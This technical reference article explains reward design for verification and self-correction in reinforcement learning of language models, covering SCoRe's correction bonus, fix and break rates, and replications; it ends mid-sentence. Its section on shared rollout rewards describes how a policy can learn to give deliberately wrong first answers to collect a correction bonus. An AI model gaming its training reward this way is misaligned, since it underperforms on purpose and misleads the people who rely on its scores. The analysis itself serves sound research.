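# Reward design for verification and self-correction in reinforcement learning of language models

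## Background: training with checkable answers, and the four outcomes of a revision

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model is given a problem and writes a solution, a program scores its answer by comparing it with one known to be right, and the training algorithm uses the score to update the model's weights. The method suits mathematics and programming because a program can compare a number with the reference answer or run tests on code.

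The usual reward depends almost entirely on whether the final answer is correct. Researchers have also tried rewarding a model for correctly judging its own answer, for fixing a wrong one, or simply for checking, and penalizing it for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Reward design for verification and self-correction means choosing these extra terms. This is difficult because a model can often earn the extra rewards without becoming more reliable.

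### How the training works

The policy π is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible output y for a given problem x. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy, including any checks and revisions. The answer key, used only during training, is the reference answer or test suite that determines whether an answer is right. The reward r is the rollout's score, in the simplest case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) surveys this kind of training, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and distinguishes it from the older approach, in which a second model trained on human preferences assigns the score.

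*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a simple example of training with checkable answers. On mathematics problems, the policy had to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule-based program could read it. On programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The only other reward term was for enclosing the reasoning in tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rollouts also grew longer, and the policy began to check and reconsider its work, although no term rewarded it for doing so. A final-answer reward therefore already produces some self-correction, and an extra term is worth adding only if it improves on that.

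Training tries to maximise the average reward minus a charge:

J = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a reference model, often the policy before this training began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The coefficient β scales this divergence to give the KL penalty, which is subtracted from the reward. With β = 0.01, if the policy is a thousand times more likely than the reference model to produce an output, the penalty for that output is 0.01 × ln 1000, about 0.07, compared with a reward of 1.

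A policy-gradient method climbs J by sampling rollouts and adjusting their probabilities. The simplest one, REINFORCE, can treat a whole output as a single action:

gradient = average of (R − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)

R is the reward minus the KL penalty, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction to move the weights to make y more probable. The baseline b is an estimate of the policy's expected reward. The update makes a rollout more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below b. Subtracting b reduces the noise in the update without biasing it, because probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting the same amount from every output's reward leaves the average update unchanged. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) showed that this old method outperformed PPO, the more elaborate standard algorithm, when training language models on human preferences.

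GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, gets its baseline from a comparison inside a group. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, the policy answers the same problem G times, and each rollout's advantage is its reward measured against the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 rollouts out of 16 are right (the arithmetic is this reference's own). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 15 out of 16 are right, each right one gets +0.26 and the wrong one gets −3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update, a limitation that *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) points out. GRPO also clips its updates, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy.

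In this basic form, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. When a rollout contains a mistake and a later correction, and its reward is above its group's average, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

There is no settled strength for the KL penalty. Its coefficient was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty. However, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO's error rose over training without the penalty, in controlled runs from scratch with a reward only at the end of each rollout. The penalty in those runs kept the policy close to the recent snapshot that had produced the rollouts, so the result does not directly apply to a penalty that uses a distant reference model.

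### Two attempts, four outcomes

Experimenters usually measure self-correction by asking the model for two attempts. The model writes a first answer, then reads an instruction to look for a mistake and writes a final answer. Experimenters score both answers against an answer key during training, but in use the model has no key and has to work out for itself whether its first answer needs changing.

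*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), the Google DeepMind study known as SCoRe, includes an example in which a model corrects a wrong answer. The problem asks for the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n itself leaves remainder 2. The first attempt computed 4 · 6 · 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. The second reduced the 8 to 1 before multiplying, got 24, and gave the correct answer, 3.

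Such a repair is a fix. A break is the reverse, a revision that turns a right answer wrong. Write a for the share of first answers that are right, ρ (the fix rate) for the share of wrong first answers that the model fixes, and δ (the break rate) for the share of right first answers that it breaks. Every problem then ends in one of four ways:

| Outcome | First answer | Final answer | Share of all problems |
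|---|---|---|---|
| Right kept | right | right | a(1 − δ) |
| Break | right | wrong | aδ |
| Fix | wrong | right | (1 − a)ρ |
| Wrong kept | wrong | wrong | (1 − a)(1 − ρ) |

"Wrong kept" includes cases where the model swaps one wrong answer for another. The final answer is right when the model has kept a right answer or fixed a wrong one, so

final accuracy = a(1 − δ) + (1 − a)ρ

Taking away the first-answer accuracy a leaves the revision gain:

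revision gain = (1 − a)ρ − aδ = ρ − (ρ + δ)a

The gain falls in a straight line from ρ, when every first answer is wrong, to −δ, when every first answer is right. It crosses zero at the break-even point

a* = ρ / (ρ + δ)

Above a*, revising lowers accuracy. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the accuracy and gain formulas in these symbols in *Confident First, Reflective Second*. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already separated the ability to keep right answers (1 − δ) from the ability to correct wrong ones (ρ). Reitich (2026) stresses in *Correction and Corruption* that the gain formula is an exact identity and assumes nothing about how models behave. It holds on any set of problems where someone has scored both answers.

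Kumar and colleagues measured Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on the MATH benchmark of competition problems before any training in self-correction. It got 52.6% right at first. Revising fixed 4.6% of all problems and broke 15.8%, which left 52.6 + 4.6 − 15.8 = 41.4% right at the end. Those percentages are shares of all problems, and turning them into rates is this reference's own calculation:

ρ = 4.6 / 47.4 ≈ 10%

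δ = 15.8 / 52.6 ≈ 30%

a* = 9.7 / (9.7 + 30.0) ≈ 24%

The model started at more than twice its break-even accuracy, so the loss of 11.2 points is expected. To break even from 52.6% with the same break rate, it would have needed to fix a third of its mistakes instead of a tenth.

Fixing more is not the only way out, and a low break rate is no guarantee either. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, published full counts for several open-weight models. Two of them, both from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, make an instructive pair beside Gemini (the break-even points are again this reference's arithmetic):

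| Model and test | a | ρ | δ | a* | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 52.6% | 10% | 30% | 24% | −11.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 65% | +25.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | 87% | −1.1 points |

The two Llama models fix the same share of their mistakes, and the larger one breaks far fewer right answers. Revising still lowers the larger model's accuracy, because it has many right answers to break and few wrong ones to fix. Reitich gives the fix rate needed to break even as the break rate δ multiplied by a/(1 − a), where a is the first accuracy. That multiplier is 3 at a first accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a break rate above 1 in 19 lowers accuracy even if the model fixes every mistake.

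It may be worse than that in practice, because the formula holds ρ fixed as a rises. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. In its sample, calculation errors made up 62% of the mistakes of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but only 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model. Calculation errors are easier to fix than a misread problem. If this pattern holds generally, training that raises first-answer accuracy will also tend to lower the fix rate.

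If ρ and δ stay the same from round to round, repeated revision moves accuracy toward the break-even point a*, whether it starts above or below. Each revision multiplies the distance between current accuracy and a* by 1 − ρ − δ. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and found that it closely matched accuracy over five rounds. At Gemini's rates, a second revision would lower accuracy from 41.4% to about 35%, and further revisions would bring it closer to 24%.

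### What prompting alone can do

Several papers had reported gains from telling a model to review its answer and try again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of those gains to experimenters using the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Right answers were therefore never revised, so δ was zero by construction. With the key used this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell slightly, to 75.1%, after one round of revision. The stronger GPT-4, also without the key, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two.

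Totals like these don't show how many wrong answers a model fixes. Reitich reexamined the GPT-4 result, a drop from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at first, and the model could have fixed any number of them, for a fix rate anywhere from zero to 100%. It therefore changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones.

Newer models do better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models without an answer key and found a gain on every benchmark when they pooled the models. The largest gain was on Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to find true/false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. On this task, Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model broke correct answers on more than 2.1% of all problems. On two harder sets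 of general reasoning and expert questions, models broke correct answers on up to 13.25% of all problems.

Zhang's wider survey is less encouraging. Revising lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 pairings of an open-weight model with a task, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. The largest gains in such surveys also need cautious interpretation. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 25 points on school arithmetic, but its first accuracy of 17.4% seems suspiciously low, and part of the gain may come from fixing badly formatted or cut-off first answers. Huang and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem on a writing task, where a better first prompt scored 81.8% and revising then lowered the score to 75.1%.

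One explanation is that a model prompted to revise its answer on a factual task often doesn't check it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) finds that the revision behaves like a second attempt, which makes sense because the model has received no new information. If the two attempts are independent and each is right with probability p, a fix has probability (1 − p)p and a break has probability p(1 − p), so the expected gain is zero. Gemini did much worse than that, with 15.8% breaks and 4.6% fixes. The request to find an error seems to have pushed the model away from right answers. Zhang's comparison of five revision prompts on BoolQ supports this, since more forceful instructions to switch answers added more breaks than fixes.

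So ρ and δ depend on the task and the prompt as well as on the model, and training can change them too. A final-answer reward acts on them only indirectly, since it pays the same for a fix as for a right answer kept, and nothing for either a break or a wrong answer kept. Researchers have built finer rewards out of these terms:

- the final answer, which the key marks right or wrong;
- the fix, which earns a correction bonus on top of the reward for the final answer;
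- the break, which costs a break penalty;
- the verdict, the model's statement that its own answer is right or wrong, which earns a verdict reward if the statement is true;
- the act of checking, which earns a checking bonus whatever the check finds;
- the cost of checking, a charge for the extra text or tool calls that a check uses up.

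## A bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one

A correction bonus gives a model extra reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one. Researchers introduced it because rewarding only right answers tends to teach a model not to revise. The model gets better at its first answer but then repeats it when prompted to look for a mistake, an outcome usually called collapse.

### Why a reward for right answers leads to collapse

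In a made-up example, two policies both end with 90% of the training problems right. One gets 90% right at the first attempt and never changes an answer. The other gets 80% right at first, then fixes half of its mistakes and breaks nothing. A reward of 1 for a correct final answer gives both policies an average of 0.9, so training doesn't favor the one that revises. Adding the same reward for a correct first answer favors the policy that never revises, which then averages 1.8 against 1.7.

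The two policies can differ a lot on new problems. If both get 60% right at first, the policy that never revises stays at 60%, while the other reaches 80% if it fixes half its mistakes. Kumar and colleagues argue that collapse happens because a large model can fit the training problems with or without revising, even though only the habit of revising helps on problems it hasn't seen.

The model's behaviour before training makes collapse even more likely. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash turned far more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, so copying its first answer would have raised its final accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying is therefore the easiest improvement to learn. Once the policy copies, it rarely changes an answer, so the reward has few fixes to reinforce. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give much the same explanation in *MM-ReCoder* for a model that writes code to reproduce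 charts. When its first program already ran, a different program was on average worse, so training favoured repetition. After training with a reward for the final result alone, the model repeated its code in 46.9% of cases and improved only 3.4% of the charts.

Experimenters measure collapse by the revision gain, the edit distance between the two attempts (usually divided by their combined length), and the answer change ratio. The answer change ratio is the share of problems on which the final answer differs from the first. The revision gain can't exceed this ratio, because correcting an answer requires changing it, so a policy that changes 2% of its answers can gain at most 2 percentage points.

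A high ratio doesn't show that revision is working, though, because it also includes revisions that turn a right answer wrong or replace one wrong answer with another. Edit distance can also mislead, because a policy can reword a whole solution without changing its answer, or fix a mistake by changing one number.

### Learning from examples of corrections

Before turning to reinforcement learning, Kumar and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example outputs. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash for many pairs of attempts at MATH problems and built two kinds of training set from them. STaR, an older method, kept the pairs in which the model had fixed a wrong answer. Pair-SFT put a wrong answer together with a separately written right one, as if the model had corrected itself. They also made a version of each set with added examples in which both attempts were right.

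| Training | First answer | Final answer | Fixes | Breaks | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% | −11.2 points |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% | −14.2 points |
| STaR, extended | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | +0.4 points |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% | +1.8 points |
| Pair-SFT, extended | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Fixes (wrong answers made right) and breaks (right answers made wrong) are shares of all problems here. Every STaR example began with a wrong answer, so none showed the model when to leave an answer alone, and it made even more breaks than before. With STaR, the added examples reduced breaks but also halved fixes. With Pair-SFT, they eliminated both, which looks like complete collapse.

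Another weakness of supervised training is that the wrong answers in its examples come from the model before training, while the trained model makes different mistakes. Kumar and colleagues tested this by having the Pair-SFT model revise first answers from the original model and from itself. As training went on, it got better at correcting the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own.

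A similar gap appeared in programming. Pair-SFT scored 59.8% at repairing faulty programs written by another model, compared with 47.3% for the untrained model. But when it revised its own programs on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

### SCoRe's two stages

Reinforcement learning removes this mismatch, because the policy trains on answers it has just generated, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Kumar and colleagues first tried plain two-turn training, which rewarded only the second attempt. Accuracy rose on both attempts, since the same weights produce both, but the gap between them didn't grow. The policy soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt.

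SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025, tries to prevent this in two stages. Write r1 and r2 for the correctness of the first and second attempts, each 1 or 0. Stage I maximises

average of r2 − β₂ · KL(first attempt ‖ base model's first attempt)

with β₂ = 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code. A much weaker KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, applies to both attempts. The strong penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the base model, meaning the model before this training. The policy therefore can't earn more by writing a better first answer and copying it. It has to improve the second attempt itself.

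Stage II lifts the strong penalty and rewards both attempts:

first attempt: r1

second attempt: r2 + α(r2 − r1), with α = 10

The added term α(r2 − r1) is the correction bonus. It is +10 for a fix, −10 for a break and 0 when correctness stays the same, so it also penalizes breaks. SCoRe uses separate credit, meaning that each attempt's reward reinforces only that attempt's tokens. The next section covers what happens when the bonus also reaches the first answer.

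For mathematics, the researchers added 4,500 MATH test problems to the usual training set and kept the other 500 for testing. For code, they trained an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and tested it on HumanEval.

| Model and test | First answer | Final answer | Fixes | Breaks | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH, untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% | −11.2 points |
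| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% | +4.4 points |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval, untrained | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | +3.0 points |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% | +12.2 points |

On MATH the revision gain improved by 15.6 points, mostly because the model learned to stop changing right answers to wrong ones. Fewer breaks account for 14.4 of those points and more fixes for only 1.2 (this reference calculated the breakdown). The break rate δ fell from 30% to 2.3% and the fix rate ρ rose from about 10% to 14.5%, which moved the break-even accuracy from 24% to 86%. On code the fix rate rose more, from 17% to 32%, while first-answer accuracy fell by about a point.

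Kumar and colleagues also trained Gemini to solve MATH problems in a single attempt, and it got 61.8% right. SCoRe got 64.4%, which is 2.6 points better, but it has to write a second solution to every problem.

That extra computation can be worthwhile. With 32 solutions per problem, taking the most common answer among independent attempts added 7.4 points of accuracy, while sampling 16 first attempts and revising each once added 10.5. With further rounds of revision, accuracy levelled off soon after the second attempt.

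The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time, again on MATH:

| Version | First answer | Final answer | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 points |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 points |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 points |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 points |
| Single-attempt training only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 points |

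The bonus accounts for only part of the revision gain, and perhaps not the largest part. More than half of the gain remains without it. Removing Stage I reduces the gain slightly more than removing the bonus does, and a model trained for a single attempt still loses accuracy when it revises.

These differences are also small in absolute terms. The 1.8-point gap between the versions with and without the bonus is nine problems out of 500, and the comparison does not measure how much results vary between training runs.

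### What the bonus changes in the update

Some algebra helps to explain why the bonus might do less than its size suggests (the derivation and the calculations in this part are this reference's own). The reward for the second attempt is

r2 + α(r2 − r1) = (1 + α)r2 − αr1

When the policy begins its revision y₂, the first answer y₁ already exists, so r1 is a fixed number. The term −αr1 is the same whatever revision follows. Its average contribution to the second attempt's update is

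−αr1 · average of ∇ log π(y₂ | x, y₁) = −αr1 · ∇(sum of all probabilities) = −αr1 · ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a baseline leaves the update unbiased for the same reason. The remaining term is (1 + α)r2, so with α = 10, the bonus multiplies the ordinary reward for a right final answer by 11.

It doesn't change the relative weight of fixes and breaks:

| First answer | Reward if the final answer is right | Reward if it is wrong | Difference |
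|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no bonus | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, no bonus | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, α = 10 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Right, α = 10 | 1 | −10 | 11 |

With the bonus, fixing a wrong answer earns 11 more than leaving it wrong, and keeping a right answer earns 11 more than breaking it. Without the bonus, both differences are 1. Kumar and colleagues describe the bonus as a heavy penalty on breaks, which do earn −10, but it increases the incentive to fix wrong answers by the same amount.

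Multiplying every reward by 11 would have little effect, because Adam, the optimizer used for SCoRe, largely adjusts for the overall size of the updates. The factor matters only relative to terms that the bonus doesn't multiply, such as the KL penalty. For example, a new way of revising might raise final accuracy by 5 points but have a KL divergence of 10 from the base model's way. At a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.10. The change adds only 0.05 to the reward without the bonus, which is less than the penalty, but 0.55 with it.

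The other term is the reward for the first attempt. The same weights produce both attempts, so an update that helps one may hurt the other. The bonus shifts the balance toward the second attempt by a factor of 11. In SCoRe's comparison, this did no visible harm to the first attempt, which was 60.0% accurate both with and without the bonus.

The bonus may also reduce noise. Suppose the baseline is a single average over rollouts with different first answers. With SCoRe's final results on MATH, the average second-attempt reward is 0.64 without the bonus and 1.08 with it. Subtracting these baselines gives the signal that each kind of rollout sends:

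| Outcome | Share of problems | Signal without bonus | Signal with bonus | Signal with bonus, divided by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right kept | 58.6% | +0.36 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Break | 1.4% | −0.64 | −11.08 | −1.01 |
| Fix | 5.8% | +0.36 | +9.92 | +0.90 |
| Wrong kept | 34.2% | −0.64 | −1.08 | −0.10 |

Without the bonus, training reinforces repeating a right answer as strongly as correcting a wrong one, and repeated right answers are ten times as common as corrections. This evens out over enough samples, but a single batch contains few right answers turned wrong to offset it. If each signal is weighted by its share of problems, rollouts where correctness changes provide nearly two thirds of the total with the bonus and about 6% without it. The bonus could help a policy that is close to collapse, although a baseline that accounted for the first answer would have the same effect without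 a bonus.

SCoRe's bonus would have had no effect in the first stage of Tang and colleagues' work on charts. In that stage, the policy wrote one initial program and several revisions of it, and GRPO compared the revisions with one another. Every revision in a group has the same r1, so the term −αr1 drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean. The factor 1 + α then drops out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

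Yet the model began revising again, and the share of repeated programs fell to 16.8%, compared with 46.9% in ordinary two-turn training. Its revisions improved 14.4% of the charts and made 8.4% worse. A second stage of ordinary two-turn training then raised its score for reproducing chart elements to 83.7 out of 100 on the first attempt and 86.0 after revision.

When Tang and colleagues added a bonus for improvement and a reward for the first answer to that second stage, the model repeated its program 81.1% of the time and the gain disappeared. They added both terms at once, so it isn't clear whether the bonus caused this result. Revising an answer is also easier in this task than in mathematics, because the model sees the chart its first program drew, or the error message if the program failed.

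### Attempts to reproduce the result

No official code for SCoRe was available to Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, a team from Tsinghua University and ByteDance Seed, the research group of TikTok's parent company. They wrote their own version as a comparison for PAG, a method in which the model judges its first answer before deciding whether to revise. They trained three open-weight models and averaged over 32 samples per problem:

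| Model and test | Plain two-turn training, first → final | SCoRe, first → final |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 62.1% → 64.0% | 61.9% → 63.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 33.3% → 35.4% | 32.0% → 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four mathematics tests | 35.8% → 36.9% | 34.8% → 37.4% |

On the smallest model, the answer change ratio fell sharply under plain training and less under SCoRe. SCoRe therefore partly prevented collapse, but the extra changes made no difference to accuracy. On the two larger models, SCoRe had a bigger revision gain than plain training, partly because its first answers were worse. Its final accuracy was higher only on Qwen2.5-7B, by half a point.

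The choice of model may explain much of this. Untrained Gemini lost 11.2 points when it revised, and most of SCoRe's improvement on MATH came from preventing that loss. Untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B lost only 0.8 points, so there was a much smaller loss to prevent.

The re-implementation also differed in its KL penalty, which could matter given the algebra. Jiang and colleagues list a KL coefficient of 0 for their training runs, so the bonus had one less term to outweigh. If that setting also applied to Stage I, no penalty kept the first answer close to the base model, and Stage I lost the feature that distinguishes it from plain two-turn training.

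They also used PPO, which trains a second network that uses the text so far to predict the reward. That network can learn to take the first answer into account, which would make the bonus less useful for reducing noise. They reported that REINFORCE, the kind of algorithm SCoRe uses, was unstable in their setting.

The size of the bonus is a less likely explanation. Jiang and colleagues used α = 1, but they also tried 5 and 10 and saw no improvement. Adding the bonus to PAG also changed final accuracy only modestly, from 64.7% to 64.4% in one version and to 65.2% in another that normalised the signals for answering and judging separately. The training set for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3 8B was also smaller, with 7,500 MATH problems compared with about 12,000 for SCoRe.

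Restoring the KL penalty might not make the method work on a small model. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied Stage I to the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and training collapsed, with the penalty on the first attempt rising sharply and the reward falling to zero. They suspected that the model revised too little to begin with. Among its wrong second answers, 93% were nearly identical to the first attempt, compared with 32% for Gemini. When the two attempts are almost the same, a penalty that discourages changes to the first also discourages changes to the second.

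To test the idea, they fine-tuned the model to give second answers that differed from its first. Training then stayed stable even with a penalty of 0.25, the value SCoRe used for code. Stage I therefore seems to need a model that already changes its answers fairly often, as Gemini did.

A model's ability to solve the problems also matters. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, trained three models on Korean mathematics with rewards only for correctness and format, then gave them wrong solutions to revise. The models corrected only 2% to 29% of them. Reinforcement learning worked better after fine-tuning had strengthened the models' reasoning in Korean. The experiment had no correction bonus, but it suggests that a bonus can't help much when a model can rarely fix its mistakes.

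Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did find positive revision gains when they reproduced SCoRe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. In *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss*, they compared SCoRe with ordinary single-answer GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. SCoRe's revision gain ranged from 1.2 to 7.6 points, but its first answers were worse than GRPO's on all four benchmarks and worse than the untrained model's on three. Averaged over the four (this reference's calculation), SCoRe's final accuracy was 52.1%, below the 54.8% that GRPO reached at the first attempt.

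Newer reasoning models can write very long solutions, which makes it hard to fit a second attempt after the first. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) used SCoRe as a comparison on Qwen3 models and doubled the length limit for this reason. The limit still often cut off the rewritten solutions on the easier test sets, which lowered SCoRe's average accuracy.

The most recent re-run, by Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, is also the closest to the original settings. They kept α = 10 and the KL coefficients of 0.1 and 0.01, but trained for 250 and 100 steps, compared with SCoRe's 3,000. They trained Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-2 9B three times each. The standard deviation of first-answer accuracy across the three runs was 3.7 points on Gemma, about twice the difference that the bonus made in the original ablation, but only 0.3 points on Qwen3-8B.

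Abbasloo and Cheng had each model write an argument against its own answer, judge the argument and answer again, instead of making SCoRe's usual second attempt. SCoRe training helped Gemma keep its accuracy in this test. Averaged over nine benchmarks, accuracy fell from 32.9% to 31.5% with SCoRe training, and from 37.0% to 23.1% with training for correctness alone.

The advantage nearly disappeared when every model received the same first answer and the same opposing argument from an outside model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the first answer was right and the argument was wrong, Gemma trained with SCoRe kept the right answer 7.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the untrained model. Qwen3-8B kept it 26.9% of the time with SCoRe and 30.6% without training.

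## Paying the first answer and the revision separately

SCoRe adds its correction bonus only to the second attempt's reward. A simpler setup sums all the rewards in a rollout and uses the total to reinforce every token. The bonus then also reinforces the first answer, so the model can learn to get that answer wrong and collect the bonus by correcting it.

### When the whole rollout shares the bonus

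With SCoRe's α = 10, the total for a rollout is

R = r1 + r2 + 10(r2 − r1) = 11·r2 − 9·r1

| First answer | Final answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 2 |
| wrong | right | 11 |
| right | wrong | −9 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 |

For a given final answer, a right first answer lowers the total by 9. It can still be worth having, because it usually leads to a right final answer. On MATH, the model that Kumar and colleagues trained with SCoRe fixed 14.5% of its wrong first answers and broke 2.3% of its right ones. At those rates, the average totals would be (the calculations in this part are this reference's own):

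right first answer: 2 − 11δ = 2 − 11 × 0.0233 ≈ 1.74

wrong first answer: 11ρ = 11 × 0.145 ≈ 1.60

So a right first answer is worth slightly more, but the order reverses once ρ + δ exceeds 2/11 (about 18.2%), and this model was at 16.8%. SCoRe's code model, which fixed 32% of its wrong first answers and broke 6% of its right ones, was well past that threshold. With a shared total, its wrong first answers would have averaged 3.51 and its right ones 1.37. Gemini 1.5 Flash was past the threshold before any training because it broke so many right answers. Its right first answers would have averaged −1.30 and its wrong ones +1.07, so a shared total would have favoured wrong first answers from the first step.

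These averages assume that the policy's mistakes are accidental. A policy that can already solve the problem gets a much higher reward by writing a wrong answer first and then correcting it. This earns 11 every time, compared with 2 for giving the right answer twice. Since a corrected error earns 1 + α, deliberate errors increase the reward whenever α is above 1.

This behavior can start with an accidental mistake. Suppose GRPO samples 16 rollouts on an easy problem. In 15 of them both answers are right, and in the last one the first answer is wrong and the revision corrects it. The mean reward is 2.56 and the standard deviation is 2.18, so the rollout with the mistake gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. The update makes a wrong first answer more likely on a problem the policy could already solve.

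Cho and colleagues saw something like this when they trained small models to correct their own code. Their reward for two attempts was

R = (r2 − r1) + γ·r1

At γ = 0, training often increased the difference between the attempts by lowering r1. At γ = 1, the formula reduces to r2, and the model didn't learn to correct itself. Values in between weaken the incentive to lower r1 but don't remove it. Two right answers earn γ and a repaired error earns 1, so for any γ below 1, a policy earns more by making an error it can always repair than by answering correctly both times.

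### What a right first answer is worth

Lin and colleagues, whose method CoFiRe appeared in October 2026, worked out the general case. Their starting point is the formula for final accuracy, rearranged to bring out the first-answer accuracy a:

final accuracy = ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a

If the fix rate ρ and break rate δ stay the same, raising first-answer accuracy by one point raises the average final-answer reward by only 1 − ρ − δ points, because revision would have fixed some of those answers anyway and will break some of the newly right ones. The gain from a more accurate first answer therefore shrinks as the policy gets better at fixing mistakes.

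A reward for improvement alone, r2 − r1, has an average equal to the revision gain, ρ − (ρ + δ)a. Each unit increase in first-answer accuracy, a, changes that average by −(ρ + δ), which is never positive. This reward therefore discourages correct first answers even when no one deliberately introduces an error.

The same method gives the value under other rewards. The formulas for the last two rows of this table, and all the numbers, are this reference's own:

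| Reward that reinforces the first answer | Value of first-answer accuracy | At SCoRe's rates on MATH | At SCoRe's rates on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer, r2 | 1 − ρ − δ | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Improvement, r2 − r1 | −(ρ + δ) | −0.17 | −0.38 |
| Shared total with α = 10 | 2 − 11(ρ + δ) | 0.15 | −2.14 |
| First answer's own correctness, r1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The final-answer reward reduces the advantage of a right first answer but doesn't normally penalize it. At worst, on a problem where the policy corrects every wrong answer and keeps every right one, right and wrong first answers earn the same reward. A wrong first answer earns more only if there is a reward for improvement.

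### CoFiRe's experiment on video questions

Lin and colleagues tested their argument on multiple-choice questions about videos, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model gets a coarse preview of the whole video and up to eight sharper frames, and commits to a first answer. It then chooses whether to trust that answer, look at the same frames again or retrieve new ones. In one example, the early frames showed two mugshots. The model retrieved frames from more than four minutes into the video, found a third mugshot and corrected its answer.

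Every trained version started from the same supervised model and used the same pool of 42,602 questions, for up to 1,000 steps. The comparison method, outcome reward, gave every token of a rollout the same credit, based on a right final answer plus a correction bonus. CoFiRe made four main changes:

- Separate credit rewards the first answer's tokens for that answer's correctness alone. The later tokens earn 1 for a fix, lose 1.5 for a break and lose 0.2 for swapping one wrong answer for another.
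- A floor increases the weight on first-answer correctness if first-answer accuracy falls more than 10 points below that of the original pretrained model.
- Answer anchoring adds a supervised loss at the one token that names the chosen option. It pulls the policy toward the pretrained model's answer, but only on questions that model got right. A KL penalty also applies at this token.
- Gradient protection keeps the revision's update from working against the first answer's.

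Gradient protection is needed because the same weights produce both answers. Write g₁ for the gradient that improves the first answer and g₂ for the one that improves the revision. When their inner product is negative, so that they pull in conflicting directions, training replaces g₂ with

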